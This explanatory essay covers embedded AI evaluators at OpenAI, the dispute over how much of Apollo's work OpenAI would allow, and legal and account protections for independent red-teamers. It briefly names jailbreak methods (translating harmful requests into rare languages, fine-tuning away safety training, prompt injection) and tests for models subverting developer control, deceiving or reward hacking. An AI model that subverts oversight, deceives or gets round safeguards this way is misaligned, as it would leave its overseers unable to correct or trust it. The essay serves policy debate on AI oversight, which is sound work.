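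In September, after details of the attack alarmed the field, the heads of several companies promised to let evaluators in. Anthropic was first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported embedded evaluators. In November METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) credits the report with prompting new concern about AI systems that build their successors. Some people have called for regulation in response.

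More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, soon set out what they thought such promises should mean. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
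- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, which can protect only certain interests, such as security and privacy.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such results.
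- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data is an exception.

The letter also cites AEF-1, the forum's existing standard for outside evaluations. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. This requirement is flexible but vague, so it leaves the developer and the evaluator to argue over how much access is enough. The evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted the standard early.

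### OpenAI's first four agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements differ a good deal.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample from snapshots of the model and read monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities, but only within that one run. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free usage.

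Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the internals of OpenAI's models during training. This is deeper access than outsiders were previously known to have had to a closed model, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work. If that is right, Goodfire is providing a useful service, but the arrangement doesn't meet the letter's first condition.

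The fullest published terms are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

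Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two large exceptions. First, OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which describes nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see. The letter would allow much less redaction. Second, Transluce can't publish any results about unreleased models, the ones the public knows least about. The board committee will receive the complete report, so someone outside management will see those results.

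Transluce itself calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR, noting that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what staff are worried about. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet.

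### Apollo's pilot and the dispute over its scope

Apollo's agreement is the most ambitious of the four on paper. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are to assess four claims about "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

1. Training did not reward it.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
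3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on the first claim and one on the rest. For the first stage, OpenAI offered selected released and unreleased models, with snapshots from their training. It also offered relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, behaviour its monitoring had flagged, and conversations with researchers.

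OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees say in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a planned test before colleagues began using a model. Apollo can publish this if it establishes the fact independently, for example from the test records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the use of informal knowledge, which is the main advantage of working on site. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom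 Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, although they can ask OpenAI to approve more people.

The arrangement was in trouble within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". In a reply quoted in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing.

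The two statements may be about different things. Chen's refers to initial access, which OpenAI may plan to expand. But even the first stage, as announced, was to include "models" and monitoring records, so access to one part of one model's training would still fall short. Nightingale's researchers concluded that the access offered was too limited to assess Apollo's claims. The talks were still going on in early December, and OpenAI could still widen the scope.

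The three access levels would not have revealed this problem. Four months is about 85 business days, more than four times the Code's minimum, so Apollo's pilot easily reaches AL3 for time. It also comes close to AL3 for information, since Apollo was due to get training data and internal test results. Yet an evaluator could have all this access for only a small part of one model's development. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing a single model's dangerous abilities before release, where the scope is usually obvious. The levels don't cover how many models an evaluator can see, whom they can talk to, what they can publish or who can change the terms halfway through. These terms may matter more for embedded evaluators than access to log-probabilities.

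### What happens when a developer refuses

No independent body can settle the Apollo dispute. Evaluators can complain publicly, as Meinke did, or leave, but they may lose later access if they do either. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, because anyone can download the weights. Its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships, which required the companies' consent.

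Government institutes have had some unusually deep access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of their design and known weaknesses. This access was also voluntary. The British institute got less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, as Apollo did. Even willing developers might have to cut the British institute's access if American rules turn out to forbid sharing new models with foreign governments.

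Evaluators also depend on employees, who will probably say little to an outsider if they fear for their jobs. The letter's ban on retaliation covers evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A clear list of approved contacts might help, because employees on it would know they are allowed to speak.

### Why access is not yet evidence

One could object that the argument over access misses the point, since an evaluator with a desk at OpenAI hasn't yet shown anything about its models. Apollo's four claims illustrate how large the gap between access and findings can be. All four are mostly claims that something does not happen. Even a narrow look at one part of training could turn up a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute such a claim, but confirming one takes much more.

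Suppose Apollo is checking the claim that models have not attempted subversion while staff were using them. It reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt. By the same arithmetic as for rare replies, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 contains one. But if staff had used the models a million times, there could still have been nearly a thousand attempts. The calculation also assumes that Apollo recognises every attempt it reads and that the sample is random. If OpenAI chooses which records Apollo reads, Apollo learns nothing about the rest.

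The objection is right that access alone proves little, but evaluators can't draw a proper sample without enough of it. The danger is that a company gets credit for hosting evaluators whether or not they could reach a conclusion. Faisal notes that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight partly by arguing that the industry can host outside evaluators instead. Mowshowitz, however, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to host them, though he believes they fall short of Altman's promise.

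Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one. This at least makes untested claims obvious. The right to publish the terms also helps. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence a company's decisions. In Transluce's published terms, OpenAI does not commit to changing or delaying a model because of the evaluators' findings.

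## Protecting researchers who test models without permission

Researchers can also test a released model without any agreement with its developer. They choose what to look for and don't need approval to publish what they find. Yong and colleagues, for example, got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests by translating them into languages that are rare in training data. Qi and colleagues showed that customers could remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, sometimes without meaning to.

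This kind of testing often breaks the developer's rules, because a researcher may check whether a model will write a scam message by asking it for one. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited much of this testing. A company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms, which also ends the account's use in every other project that relies on the model.

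The company might also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows suits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite were against security researchers. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright suit.

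It is hard to say how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They report from informal conversations that some people test milder attacks than they would like, or share findings only with close contacts. Those conversations did not include anyone the risks had deterred altogether.

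In March 2024, several researchers launched an open letter asking companies to protect independent testing, and the Knight First Amendment Institute published an accompanying post. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) later cited the large number of signatories as evidence that research was suffering. The signatures show that many people were worried, but not how many had dropped a project.

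### The rules at seven companies

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024. Most offered no protection to people who test a model's behavior rather than look for ordinary security flaws, such as ways into other users' accounts.

| Company | Protection for testing a model's behaviour | Explains its enforcement | Gives users reasons | Offers appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
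| OpenAI | Partial: covers "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Partial: permits adversarial tests, without a legal promise | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | None: security flaws only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | None: security and privacy flaws only | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

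OpenAI added its protection after reading a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

Midjourney offered appeals, but it repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work, without warning or explanation. Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his posting results. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money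 from You". Southen's is the only suspension that the paper describes in any detail, but he is one of its 23 authors, so his case is not independent support for its argument.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The company treats such research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under the DMCA, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith.

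A technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account. The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and reinstates researchers it wrongly suspended. It also agrees not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. Both commitments cover tests for any flaw, including tests that produce text or images that the company's usage policy bans.

In return, researchers accept duties like those in computer security:

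- They test only the systems that the policy covers.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They don't publish details if doing so would be illegal.
- They don't disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users.
- If they come across other people's data, they stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

A company can give up only its own legal claims, so it cannot protect a researcher from prosecution. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even as a test. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such testing.

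### Who decides what counts as good faith

Neither promise protects researchers much if the company alone judges whether they acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. However, companies might accept only a few partners or exclude the more critical ones.

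Alternatively, the company could keep policing accounts itself but hear appeals under published criteria, ideally with an independent reviewer. This takes less work because only disputed cases need review, but a researcher may lose weeks of access while waiting for a decision.

The detailed version in the paper's appendix combines registration in advance with appeals afterwards. Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a chatbot that refuses to write scam messages in English will write them in a less common language. She registers her name, API key, university, topic and timetable, and lists the rules her prompts will break. She then sends several hundred prompts, and the company's monitoring flags her account.

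The company finds the researcher's registration and checks whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether the prompts fit her stated plan, and whether she has followed the disclosure rules. If she passes, it would normally leave the account open. If it still has concerns, it can suspend her, but it must tell her university or supervisor why. She can appeal, and should get a decision within about 30 days. Meanwhile, she reports the flaw through the same system, and she can publish after the agreed 90 days.

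Without a safe harbor, the company may close the researcher's account as soon as its monitoring flags her, before she has measured how often the trick works. It may do so without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and she then can't check whether a later fix succeeded. If the company hasn't noticed her, reporting the flaw means admitting that she broke its terms. She may decide to say nothing, or to post the trick on social media, where scammers can read it before the company has fixed anything.

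The scheme would help Southen less, because an artist working at his own expense may have no recognised institution behind him, and the appendix's rules let the company suspend an unregistered account. Unlike the legal safe harbor, this version of the technical one depends on who researchers are as well as how they behave.

### Why company programmes are not enough

Longpre and colleagues consider company access programmes, where researchers apply for permission, an inadequate substitute for protecting those who test without it. They say that selection seems to favour people who know someone at the company, and that some applicants never hear back. They add that the programmes have too little money and staff, and that companies can prefer researchers who share their outlook.

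*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) is a survey of the field for Mozilla, conducted mostly in March and April 2024. The Living Library's summary lists complaints that companies often gave access only to researchers whose work matched company priorities, and that costs were high.

The programmes have continued. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) linked to researcher access programmes at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides offering research credits, OpenAI commissions work from a network of outside testers it vets. Some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). These programmes can pay for useful work, and embedded evaluators get much deeper access, but neither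 arrangement helps a researcher the company has turned down.

### Misusers posing as researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers. Protection depends on conduct, so a company could still sue someone who used a model for fraud or ignored the disclosure rules.

This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the fact, but less well for suspensions, which are partly meant to stop harm before it happens. A user who has already obtained instructions for a weapon will still have them after losing an appeal. Registration helps, because an impostor would need an institution's backing and a plan that fits the prompts, but a dishonest member of a real laboratory could have both. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty, and that the trade-off needs more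 empirical study.

The risk has also grown since 2024, as models have become much better at attacking software. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to promise not to sue over any good-faith test, but to require advance review for tests of the most dangerous abilities. They could also keep their filters on, since the proposed commitments cover only penalties and do not require a model to answer. A safe harbor might therefore do little for the safety researchers who complained in 2026 that safeguards against cyberattacks were blocking their work.

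### The copyright exemption

Supporters also sought protection from the US government. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and an existing one covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Several researchers who co-wrote the safe harbor paper backed the idea, as did HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). They wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too.

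Groups responsible for copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the proposed exemption could extend to disc players that contain AI. They also argued that the real obstacle was companies' terms of service, which the U.S. Copyright Office has no power to change. In the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, agreed with the second argument. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended against an exemption. She thought the testing described to her was unlikely to violate section 1201. The restrictions came from companies' control of their own online services, and an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

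HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* is optimistic about the decision. If section 1201 does not cover ordinary adversarial prompts, researchers have one less law to fear. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, probably remain illegal under section 1201, and that researchers may still be liable under the CFAA. The Register suggested that Congress might want to act.

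The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers should keep theirs until 2030.

### What companies have promised since

In January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the nearest thing to an industry-wide legal safe harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if a third party does. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it was needed partly because the US Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For disputes under its older safe harbor for security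 research, HackerOne tells both sides to look to common best practice. This is fairer than letting the company decide, but there is still no independent judge.

Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop named no frontier developer that had signed up. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal a security flaw without notice from the company, but also says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

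In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these include prompt injection, in which text written by someone else takes control of an AI agent. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from its policy on publishing security flaws and directs people to separate channels for safety issues. A bounty gives researchers a place to send their findings and a reason to do so, but it does not in itself commit the company to leaving them alone if it dislikes the research.

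Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test released models and follow certain rules of conduct. But the promise covers evaluators the company has accepted, so someone who tests a model without applying gets no clear protection from it.

### Getting a report to everyone affected

A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher may have to report it to each company separately. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and many of the researchers the team consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The team found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the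 same flaw.

The team built a form with six required fields that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and public databases. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the user to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. Researchers can also download the finished report and send it themselves.

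The team tested prototypes with security researchers but hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also makes legal protection more important. The student with the scam messages could use it to notify five developers at once, but if she had tried the trick on all their models, she would be telling five companies that she may have broken their terms.
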